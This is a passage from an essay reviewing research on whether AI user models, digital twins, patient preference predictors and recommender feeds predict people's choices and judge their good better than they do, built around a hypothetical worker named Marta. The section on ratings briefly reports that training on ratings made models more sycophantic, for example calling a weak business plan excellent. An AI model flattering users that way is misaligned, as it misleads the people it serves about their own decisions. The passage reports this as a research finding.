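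The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Much of the difference depended on how often people made a particular kind of inconsistent choice. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination because the second pair is the first with both chances cut to a quarter. The two agents did about equally well for participants who never made such a reversal, but the agent with the choices led by about six percentage points for those who made all four reversals that the questions allowed.

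Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But the match rate counts every later choice as correct, so an agent also earned a point for predicting a choice that the person might have taken back after seeing the inconsistency.

Participants also had to pick which agent would decide for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that went on to match them better, which is not reliably different from the 50% expected by chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do better, so the poor choices came mostly from wrong expectations. On average, people who relied on their own instructions wrongly expected those instructions to do better. The women in the speed-dating study made a similar mistake when they trusted a man's profile more than another woman's rating. In the lottery experiment, though, people had to judge both themselves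 and a piece of software, and few can have known how well it would infer their preferences from 13 choices.

Both agents relied on information that the participant had supplied, so the experiment compares two ways for people to tell a machine what they want. Ellis and Huang did not ask participants to forecast their own second set of choices, so the experiment doesn't compare the machine's predictions with the person's own. Participants might have found such forecasts hard. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026) describes an experiment by the economists Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty in which most people could not foresee their own later actions well enough to make better decisions in the present.

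The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. In about a quarter of cases, the two agents predicted different choices for the same person on the same question. When Ellis and Huang gave one agent both the choices and the instructions, Claude's predictions matched the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4's in 49%. A company that builds an assistant therefore decides, perhaps unintentionally, how much weight to give a customer's words relative to their past choices. This hardly matters for lotteries with small prizes, but it would matter if Marta told an assistant to help her leave the payroll office and it also had eleven years of evidence that she stays. Ellis and Huang note that when people give in to temptation or say what sounds respectable, it may be unclear which preferences are the true ones.

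### What personal information adds

A user model's advantage over Mill's outsider is supposed to come from what it records about one particular person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured that advantage in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 rated answers from 1,396 people.

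The study measured how often a model could tell which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A simple model trained on other people's ratings, with no information about the participant, got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding the participant's stated priorities did not detectably improve its predictions, and adding demographic details made them worse. The largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points, from comments the participant had written about other conversations. A stronger model gained 1.11 points by making better use of other people's ratings, still without personal information. Almost all the accuracy in this study came from the general presumptions that Mill distrusted, though predictions based on them were wrong for about one pair in three.

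Participants' tastes differed consistently, for example in how much they favoured longer answers, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's taste. When Chen and colleagues estimated each participant's preferences separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates correlated only 0.02 on average. Their simulations showed that we should expect such a low correlation from so little data, even when people's preferences really differ.

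People's stated priorities were also more informative than the prediction results suggest. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, and found almost no link between what people said they valued and what they rewarded. They then measured each quality by how strong other participants had judged each AI model to be on it. By this measure, people tended to favour models that were strong on the qualities they said mattered to them.

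The researchers learned more from people's specific requests than from their general priorities. Length predicted ratings more strongly than any other feature, although the survey had never asked about it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. So whether people seem to know what they want depends partly on whether the researcher has measured what they were talking about.

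The PRISM answers came from 2023 models, but newer work with the same people found something similar. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 participants returned after two years and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers trained one model on each individual's earlier ratings and another on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was a generic model, and the fourth had a written description of the user. After the opening message, people preferred the individually trained model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the generic one 22.0%, and the one with the written description 17.7%. After whole conversations, the individually trained model scored about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale.

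Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the part of each participant. When it read that person's four conversations, it picked their favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own rankings and ratings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Although the simulation predicted individual preferences poorly, its overall ranking of the models was close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of estimated model strengths.

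### AI copies of individuals

Other researchers have tried to simulate a whole person with a digital twin, a language model that receives a long record about someone and instructions to answer as that person would. In a 2024 study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games, so the researchers could see how often people gave the same answers.

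Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that the first AI copies of people matched their survey answers 85% as accurately as those people did when they answered again two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared several kinds of information.

| What the prediction used | Survey answers matched |
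|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A copy given the interview and the other survey answers therefore reaches about 92% of people's own consistency. Always guessing the most common answer, with no knowledge of the person, would score about 75% on the same scale. Some of the gain over that baseline comes from repeating what people had said in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about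 four in ten. A full-time student, for example, is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

However, the richer records did not help to predict participants' choices in the games, where they decided how much money to share, entrust to a partner or put into a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' average error was 0.27 with demographic details alone and 0.29 with the full records. Guessing the sample's average gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. What people said about themselves helped to predict their other answers but not their choices when money was at stake, and Mill's claim about knowledge covers both.

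A team based mostly at Columbia University ran a larger test. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had asked more than 2,000 people over 500 questions about personality, reasoning and economic preferences, among other topics. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used these answers to build digital twins, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

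Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between a person's answers and those of their twin, a model meant to copy them, as a share of the answer scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The measure is generous, since random answers scored 0.629. Twins given the full record scored 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The twins' answers were closer to that model's answers than to those of the people they were copying.

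The full record did help to tell people apart. Across participants, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographic facts and 0.08 with no information about the person. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without better accuracy. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic facts might say 3 for both, and twins with the full record might say 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but the twins with the full record put the two people in the right order. In the terms used for forecasts of feelings, the record improved relative accuracy and left absolute accuracy almost unchanged. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and Peng and colleagues liken it to the one between height and intelligence.

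They tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without doing much better. Later results from Park and colleagues were more favourable. Copies that had only demographic facts again resembled a generic model more than the person, but copies that also had the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%. Evidently, a copy with a rich enough record can reflect a person's own attitudes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer personality from what people had written, and found that they mostly stayed close to generic guesses, even where their average error was low. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, for some traits.

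### Answers that change

People who took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, gave the same answer to only four questions in five. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of change in moral judgements by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, and how much they used to drink. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices, spread over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged.

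On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Models trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, the models mostly got worse as more time passed since their training.

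Individual records clearly helped here. Models trained on one person's choices made fewer errors than a model trained on many people's pooled choices, although the models also differed in design. Each person had made at least 180 choices about patients described by the same eight facts, whereas a PRISM participant had rated answers in about six conversations on any subject. A user model is likely to be most accurate when someone makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, unlike Marta's one-time decision to change career.

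Keswani and colleagues found signs that people's preferences changed in several ways. Some people came to rely more on the fact they thought most important, which could mean that they had worked out what they believed or that they were tired. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. The researchers could not tell from the choices alone which changes came from reflection and which from inattention. They therefore ask whether an AI system should match the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture of the two, or neither. Their participants were judging what was fair to strangers, but the question is just as hard when people judge their own good.

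### Who sets the standard

Suppose the hospital offers Marta ten Saturday shifts over one spring. In January she says she will turn them all down so she can work on gardens. A system with years of her records predicts that she will accept all ten. She accepts eight. The next winter she goes through her diary and concludes that three of the eight were worth doing because she needed the money. She had accepted the other five because she was afraid of disappointing her manager, and she was right to refuse the two she turned down.

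| Prediction | Matches what she did | Matches what she later thought best |
|---|---|---|
| Marta: she will decline all ten | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| The system: she will accept all ten | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The system predicted Marta's behaviour much better than her plan did, but her plan was much closer to what she later thought was good for her. If she had instead thought in the winter that all eight shifts were worth it and the two refusals were right, the system would have beaten her plan 8 to 2 on both measures. Its score for predicting her behaviour is the same in both cases, so we can't use that score to determine which case is true.

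The criterion problem is that when researchers score a prediction against a person's own later answers or choices, that person sets the standard. A system that does well has shown that it can forecast those answers or choices, which is all the lottery and twin experiments could have shown. For Marta, such results would concern her future choices and what she would say about her attitudes, but not her good, the last row of the earlier table. The same problem arises for anyone who scores a recommender system by clicks, a patient preference predictor (a model that estimates which treatment a patient who cannot decide would have chosen) by patients' stated choices, or an AI portrait of someone's values by whether they recognise themselves in it.

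Marta's judgment in the winter does not settle what is good for her either. She may have forgotten how pleasant some of the Saturdays were, and a hedonist would want to know how she felt at the time. Someone with an objective account of her good might look at her health and friendships. But somebody has to supply the information for each of these criteria, and for her winter judgment and her feelings at the time, that person is again Marta.

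An AI model could predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them and still not know their good better than they do. Suppose Marta has a usual answer to every question on a yes-or-no survey and gives it 90% of the time, with random lapses the other 10%. If she takes the survey twice, her answers agree when she gives the usual answer both times or lapses both times, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A system that always predicts her usual answer will match her 90% of the time, though it has nothing beyond her own usual answers. If some of the apparent lapses were really changes of mind, its predictions would reflect a view she had started to give up.

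The criterion can also count a better judgement as a mistake. Peng and colleagues found that the twins answered factual questions correctly where the people did not, and chose more like the rational agents of economic theory. They rightly treat this as a distortion, because the twins were supposed to copy people. For a desire theorist who counts only informed desires, though, a twin that departs from Marta's answer because it knows more about pensions might be nearer to her good. Park and colleagues found the same excess of rationality in the economic games, where it meant keeping more money, which well-informed people don't always want to do. A score for resemblance can't distinguish a departure that brings a twin nearer to a person's good from one that just makes it a worse copy.

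Ratings have a similar weakness. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic, meaning quicker to flatter and agree, and participants rated sycophantic answers higher. A system that had learned Marta's ratings perfectly might tell her that her business plan is excellent even if it isn't.

The forecast may influence even a person's later choices. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which people who believed that an AI could predict their decisions chose differently because of it, though some insisted that the prediction had played no part. If an assistant tells Marta in January that she will still be in the payroll office in June, and she believes it, she may stop trying to leave. The forecast would then come true partly because she had heard it.

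## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot speak

A forecast of what a patient in a coma would choose cannot influence her, and she cannot correct it. Suppose Marta has a severe stroke, and her doctors need to know whether to try to restart her heart if it stops. She left no instructions, so they ask her brother. In many countries he is supposed to follow the rule of substituted judgment and decide as Marta would have if she still could, rather than by what he would want for himself or what he thinks is best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual part of this rule, the question of what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances, from the moral claim that others should act on the answer.

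*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked decision-making capacity when key treatment decisions were due. Many patients have no advance directive, a document that states how a person wants to be treated if they can no longer decide. Existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand.

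These cases are a clean test of what outsiders know, because nobody can defer to the patient. When Marta was thinking of leaving the payroll office, her brother could let her decide. Now her doctors have to rely on someone else's account of her wishes, and they need to know whose account is most accurate. The relatives whom hospitals consult have usually known the patient for years and have a strong personal attachment to them, so they are among the outsiders Mill thought most likely to care.

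### How often relatives are right

Researchers cannot check a prediction with an unconscious patient, so they test pairs of people who can both speak. One person says which treatments they would want in a series of imagined emergencies, and a relative separately predicts their answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left you in a coma and on a ventilator, and after a few months your doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. The question is whether you would want the doctor to try to revive you if your heart stopped.

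*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of this kind, covering 2,595 pairs and 19,526 predictions. Relatives were right about 68% of the time. People whom patients had chosen to speak for them did no better than those the law appointed by default, and in several studies doctors did worse than relatives. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help either, though *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients with conditions such as dementia, lists a 1994 study in which relatives who had done so predicted more accurately. The median agreement across the studies in that review was 71%.

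Relatives also overrate their knowledge. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over about their partners' end-of-life wishes and compared the answers with what the partners had said. Between 35% and 81% of respondents were right, depending on the question, yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The confident respondents were right more often, though. Meier and colleagues cite earlier findings that relatives frequently attribute their own preferences to the patient, the same mistake Mill feared from a public that judges by its own tastes.

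Even the 68% figure may overstate relatives' skill at predicting patients' choices, because in many scenarios most people choose alike. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives correctly predicted 76.5% of patients' choices in four imagined strokes. One scenario offered a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Relatives were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right for 97.5% of them. Relatives identified only one of the five patients who refused it.

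The kappa statistic corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Patients and relatives each said "yes" 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would make them agree in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1% of cases. They agreed in 96.0%, which gives a kappa of (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This was the highest kappa of the four scenarios. The relatives mostly knew what people in general would want and added little about the particular person they had been asked to represent.

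### Rules and trained models

If relatives mostly rely on what people in general want, a simple rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues wrote one using opinion research about Americans. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they do not. When a scenario gave no numbers, the rule predicted "yes" if the description was hopeful and "no" if it was gloomy. It matched 78.5% of patients' choices, compared with 78.4% for relatives in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than relatives' overall 68%, probably because the scenarios the rule could handle were easier than the rest.

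In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler, one of the three researchers behind that rule, proposed a fuller version called a patient preference predictor. They wanted to survey a large number of people about their backgrounds, their attitudes and the treatments they would choose, and use the correlations to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered having doctors and relatives treat the estimate as an aid to discussion, a default that a relative may reject, or a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values can override.

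The first working predictor to use machine learning came a decade later. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in a patient's health records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best result was 70.6%.

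Meier and colleagues studied 667 people from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of whom wanted resuscitation. A rule that always predicted "yes" would therefore be right about 63% of the time, so the best model, at about 70%, seems to have gained roughly seven points from information about the individual. The comparison is approximate because the two studies analysed different subsets of the participants. The partners in the survey could also answer "don't know", which may account for some of the models' lead. The predictor appears to be better than partners, who do badly at this task, but it is still wrong about three people in ten.

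The evidence for large language models is weaker. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that models like GPT-4 can predict average choices about 70% of the time when the data vary little between patients. It remains unclear whether they can predict the choices of individuals who differ from one another, which a predictor must do to be useful to Marta's doctors.

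None of these scores comes from a patient who was actually unable to decide. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues explain in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) why such a score is hard to obtain. Often there is no record of what the patient wanted. The patient cannot confirm a prediction while incapacitated and may die without recovering. Patients who recover may have changed, so their answers may differ from those they would have given before. Researchers therefore test predictions against healthy people's answers to imagined cases, which brings back the criterion problem because the person being predicted again sets the standard.

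### Whether the evidence has to be about the patient

Some critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal would object even to an accurate predictor. Shalowitz and colleagues had illustrated the idea with a 70-year-old Native American man who has a doctorate, severe Alzheimer's disease and now pneumonia. They argued that if 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, that is strong evidence that he would too. The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin replied that statistics about similar people are the wrong kind of evidence for a decision made in his name. In its strictest form, the objection is that people deciding for him should use only the reasons and evidence he would have used. He might have refused antibiotics because he dreaded outliving his memory, but hardly because other men with doctorates refuse them. A related objection is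 that people are entitled to be treated as possible exceptions to a statistic.

Patients can have preferences about how a decision is made as well as about the treatment. Many seem willing to accept a predictor. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) asked 1,169 people whether they would want one to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. Of these, 78.9% said yes and 15.2% said no. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 relatives with experience of such decisions supported the idea. The other five said they would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests instead of guessing at the patient's choice.

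Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to answer the objection by proposing to train a large language model further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Their example is a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state since a cardiac arrest six months earlier. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Rid and Wendler's predictor might show that most young women like her would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

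Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a model fails whatever the patient has written. If the records contain direct evidence of what the patient wanted, doctors and relatives should read it themselves, because training strips out when the patient said something, to whom, and whether it was a joke. Without such evidence, the model relies on patterns from other people's writing. It then works like the population-based predictor, except that the family may believe the answer came from the patient.

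Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain damaged after a car crash. She might survive on life support but would be paralysed. If she wrote to a close friend a month ago that she could think of nothing worse, that message is better evidence than a model's one-line summary of it. If she never wrote about anything similar, the model might still answer that she wants life support. In the most realistic case, the evidence conflicts. Alice has told her family for years that withdrawing life support is a sin, as her church teaches, but she recently confided doubts to a friend. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view she expressed most often, even if she no longer held it. Marchegiani would instead build a search tool that quotes relevant passages with their dates and sources and sorts them for and against treatment, so that the family and doctors could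 weigh them.

Marchegiani's proposal that the family read the patient's record is persuasive when the record contains one clear statement. It is less persuasive when the record contains many weak clues, such as how Alice coped with an earlier illness or what she said about a grandparent's nursing home. Relatives already remember many such clues and still misjudge about a third of choices, so giving them more to read may not be enough. A model might combine weak clues better than they do, though the experiments with AI copies of people give only mixed support for that.

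The search tool also has to interpret what it finds. Marchegiani's sample output includes an email telling new colleagues that faith is a big part of who she is among the evidence that Alice would want treatment, and her registration as an organ donor among the evidence that she would not. Only general assumptions about religious people and organ donors connect either fact to life support. The family can at least see the email and disagree with how the tool sorted it, which they could not do with a trained model's prediction.

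The bioethicist Marco Annoni argued that autonomy involves taking part in the decision as well as getting the preferred outcome, so his objection would apply even if a model were always right. According to Marchegiani, Earp and colleagues accepted this but replied that a model trained on the patient's own words keeps a connection to the patient's values that population statistics lack. Annoni still held that a preference has authority only if the patient expressed it through a specific act of self-determination, and that an attitude software infers from old emails is not such an act. Marchegiani answers that some messages may qualify, for example a long exchange in which someone concludes that they want to donate their organs.

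The 2026 reply by Earp and colleagues, published a month before Marchegiani's paper, responds to earlier criticisms. They mostly compare the proposed model with the way hospitals decide now. They answer the complaint that a language model cannot understand a patient's reasons by arguing that it helps to know whether Grandpa wants treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They respond to the suggestion that hospitals should promote advance directives instead by saying that decades of trying have had little success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox had warned that a model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem to be settled by testing, and point out that Starke and Jox have since helped to build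 a predictor.

Earp and colleagues are too optimistic in one part of their reply. They cite the 85% score of the first AI copies of individual Americans, and say that similar accuracy on medical questions would far exceed what most relatives achieve. But that score is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, while the relatives' 68% is the plain share of answers they got right. Measured by the plain share, newer copies given only an interview scored 69%. The survey questions were harder to guess than a yes-or-no question about treatment, so the 69% and 68% are not equivalent, but comparing 85% with 68% exaggerates the difference.

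### Patients who can still speak

Both sides of this dispute accept the same order of authority. If patients can decide, their decision stands. If they cannot, others should follow the wishes they expressed earlier, or if there are none, the wishes they are presumed to have had. If those are also unknown, others should act in their best interests. A predictor's output counts as a presumed wish. Funer and Hempeler rank expressed wishes higher because they are more direct evidence of what the patient wants and because they are also choices. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who describe advance directives as "performative, not merely evidentiary". A directive, like a will, has force because the person signed it, and a better prediction of what they would have signed does not replace it.

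A predictor's success with unconscious patients therefore shows little about whether it can judge Marta's good better than she can while she is awake. It may predict her choices better than her brother can, but under the best-judge premise she is already a better judge than outsiders like him. No study in this field has compared a predictor with a patient's own decision, because researchers score the predictions against the patient's own answer.

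Marta's preferences may have changed between last year, when she could answer a survey, and now, when she needs treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stay stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. For those patients, a predictor that perfectly captured what they once said would be out of date, and so would their advance directives. Someone who can still speak can report a change of mind, which may be the strongest practical reason to ask them.

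An advance directive also resembles the irrevocable choices that Mill doubted most, because a healthy person who refuses life support rather than live with paralysis has never been paralysed. Research on affective forecasting suggests that such a person may overestimate how unhappy they would be. Under substituted judgment, doctors should still follow the refusal, because the standard is what the patient would choose, even though following it correctly could leave the patient worse off. Refolo and colleagues note that preferences also matter under the best-interests rule, as strong evidence of a person's well-being. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues for using AI predictions in best-interests decisions as well. The prediction would then serve as a proxy for the patient's good, and no accuracy score has measured how well it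 does that.

Earp and colleagues move in a similar direction in their reply to the philosopher Ben Schwan, who asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values. They chose values. If a patient refused intravenous drugs only because of a morbid fear of needles, they say, doctors should not withhold the drugs once the patient is unconscious. Giving the drugs seems humane, although doctors ordinarily have to accept the same refusal from a conscious patient. Anyone who relied on such a predictor would be claiming to know the patient's values better than the patient's own choice expressed them. The studies so far cannot support that claim, because they count a prediction as correct when it matches the patient's choice.

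Developers are already adapting these systems for people who can speak. The National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that would learn a person's priorities and suggest treatments to match. The page reports 86.7% agreement between an early prototype and its users. That figure comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 people each trained an AI proxy on five imagined decisions about resuscitation. Participants recorded their own choice, saw the proxy's recommendation and its reasons, and then said whether they agreed.

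The participants agreed with the proxy in 65 of the 75 cases. In nine of those 65, the proxy had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, so it had matched people's own prior choices in only 56 cases, or 75%. Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one of their stated preferences during the session, such as how much pain they would accept in return for a longer life. Sim and colleagues think the proxy's reasoning may have helped people to reflect. It may also have led them to give up a view they held for good reasons, and their agreement would look the same in either case.

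## What people click and what they endorse on recommender systems

A company that runs a video app records thousands of choices by each user, but it hardly ever learns what the user thinks of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its app attaches a one-tap satisfaction question to about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those questions, so the company gets an answer for less than one view in 10,000.

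Recommender systems learn mostly from behaviour instead. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified version of the rule that scores posts for each user:

score = 1 × chance of a like + 3 × chance of a comment + 10 × chance of a share + 4 × expected viewing time − penalties

The penalties cover probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Suppose Marta would view two posts for equally long and share neither. She has a 10% chance of liking the first and would never comment on it, which adds 0.10 to its score. She has a 2% chance of liking the second and a 10% chance of arguing with its author in the comments, which adds 0.32, so the second post appears higher in her feed.

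Ranking by such predictions is called engagement-based ranking, and it treats what people respond to as what they want to see. A record of clicks can challenge the best-judge premise only if clicks track what is good for people, or at least what they would endorse on reflection. Researchers have tested whether clicks track endorsement by asking users directly.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

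Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This second list reflects whom the person chose to follow, so any difference between the lists comes from the ranking.

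Participants then went through all the tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions the author expressed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet affected their view of people on the other side.

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed showed angrier tweets than a newest-first list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit for comparing effects measured on different scales). The ranked feed's political tweets were more hostile to the other side, by 0.24, and left readers thinking worse of that side. Readers valued these political tweets less than those in the newest-first list, by 0.18, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranked feed's, by 0.06. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore a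 weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for politics.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from their set of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. However, most of the change came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Nobody used this feed, and about half of the tweets available for it came from the engagement ranking, so the simulation can't show what a platform could do with all its posts.

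*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same platform, suggests why engagement can mislead. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X stated their own values, such as caring, tradition and security, and an AI model labelled the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The researchers then correlated the order of the values in users' statements with their order in the feeds, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

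| What the researchers compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X's ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from the accounts people followed also matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. People's likes and reposts therefore agreed with their stated values, while their replies had almost no connection with those values. X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to, and that the ranking then shows them more of those posts.

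They have not tested this explanation causally, and the engagement figures rest on only 961 actions by 149 people. A repeat of the study found a slightly positive match between Republicans' values and the posts X promoted. Still, the scoring rule above counts Marta's argument with a stranger in the post's favour, though anyone who saw it would guess that she disagreed with him.

### Actual and ideal preferences

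Someone drawn to celebrity gossip may wish they were drawn to something else. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one recommender for people's actual preferences and another for their ideal ones. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models on the answers to predict both preferences from how a person had responded to other articles, such as by saving one for later.

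In the main experiment, new participants responded to 42 articles, and the models predicted their preferences for ten more. Some participants then received the article the models predicted they would most want to read, others the one they would ideally want to read, and the rest a random one. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The main analysis covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. All the measures below except the first use a seven-point scale.

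| | Article fitted to actual preferences | Article fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Khambatta and colleagues conclude that targeting ideal preferences makes users better off, but whether it does depends on what a person's good is. A hedonist would look at the enjoyment row, where the article that people actually wanted did better. A desire theorist who counts only considered desires would look at the two rows below it. The experiment measured people's feelings about a single article just after they read it, so it can't show whether a year of reading articles that match their ideal preferences would leave them better off by either standard.

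The models predicted from behaviour what new people would endorse, but only because other people had already told the researchers which articles they would ideally read. Without those answers, the researchers could have used the same clicks only to predict further clicks.

### Foreseeing one's own phone use

People can know their own habits even when what they click differs from what they endorse. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American adults for about twelve weeks. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they spent on social media, web browsers and YouTube. The economists paid some participants, chosen at random, to cut their use for three weeks, and gave some a tool for setting daily limits on particular apps.

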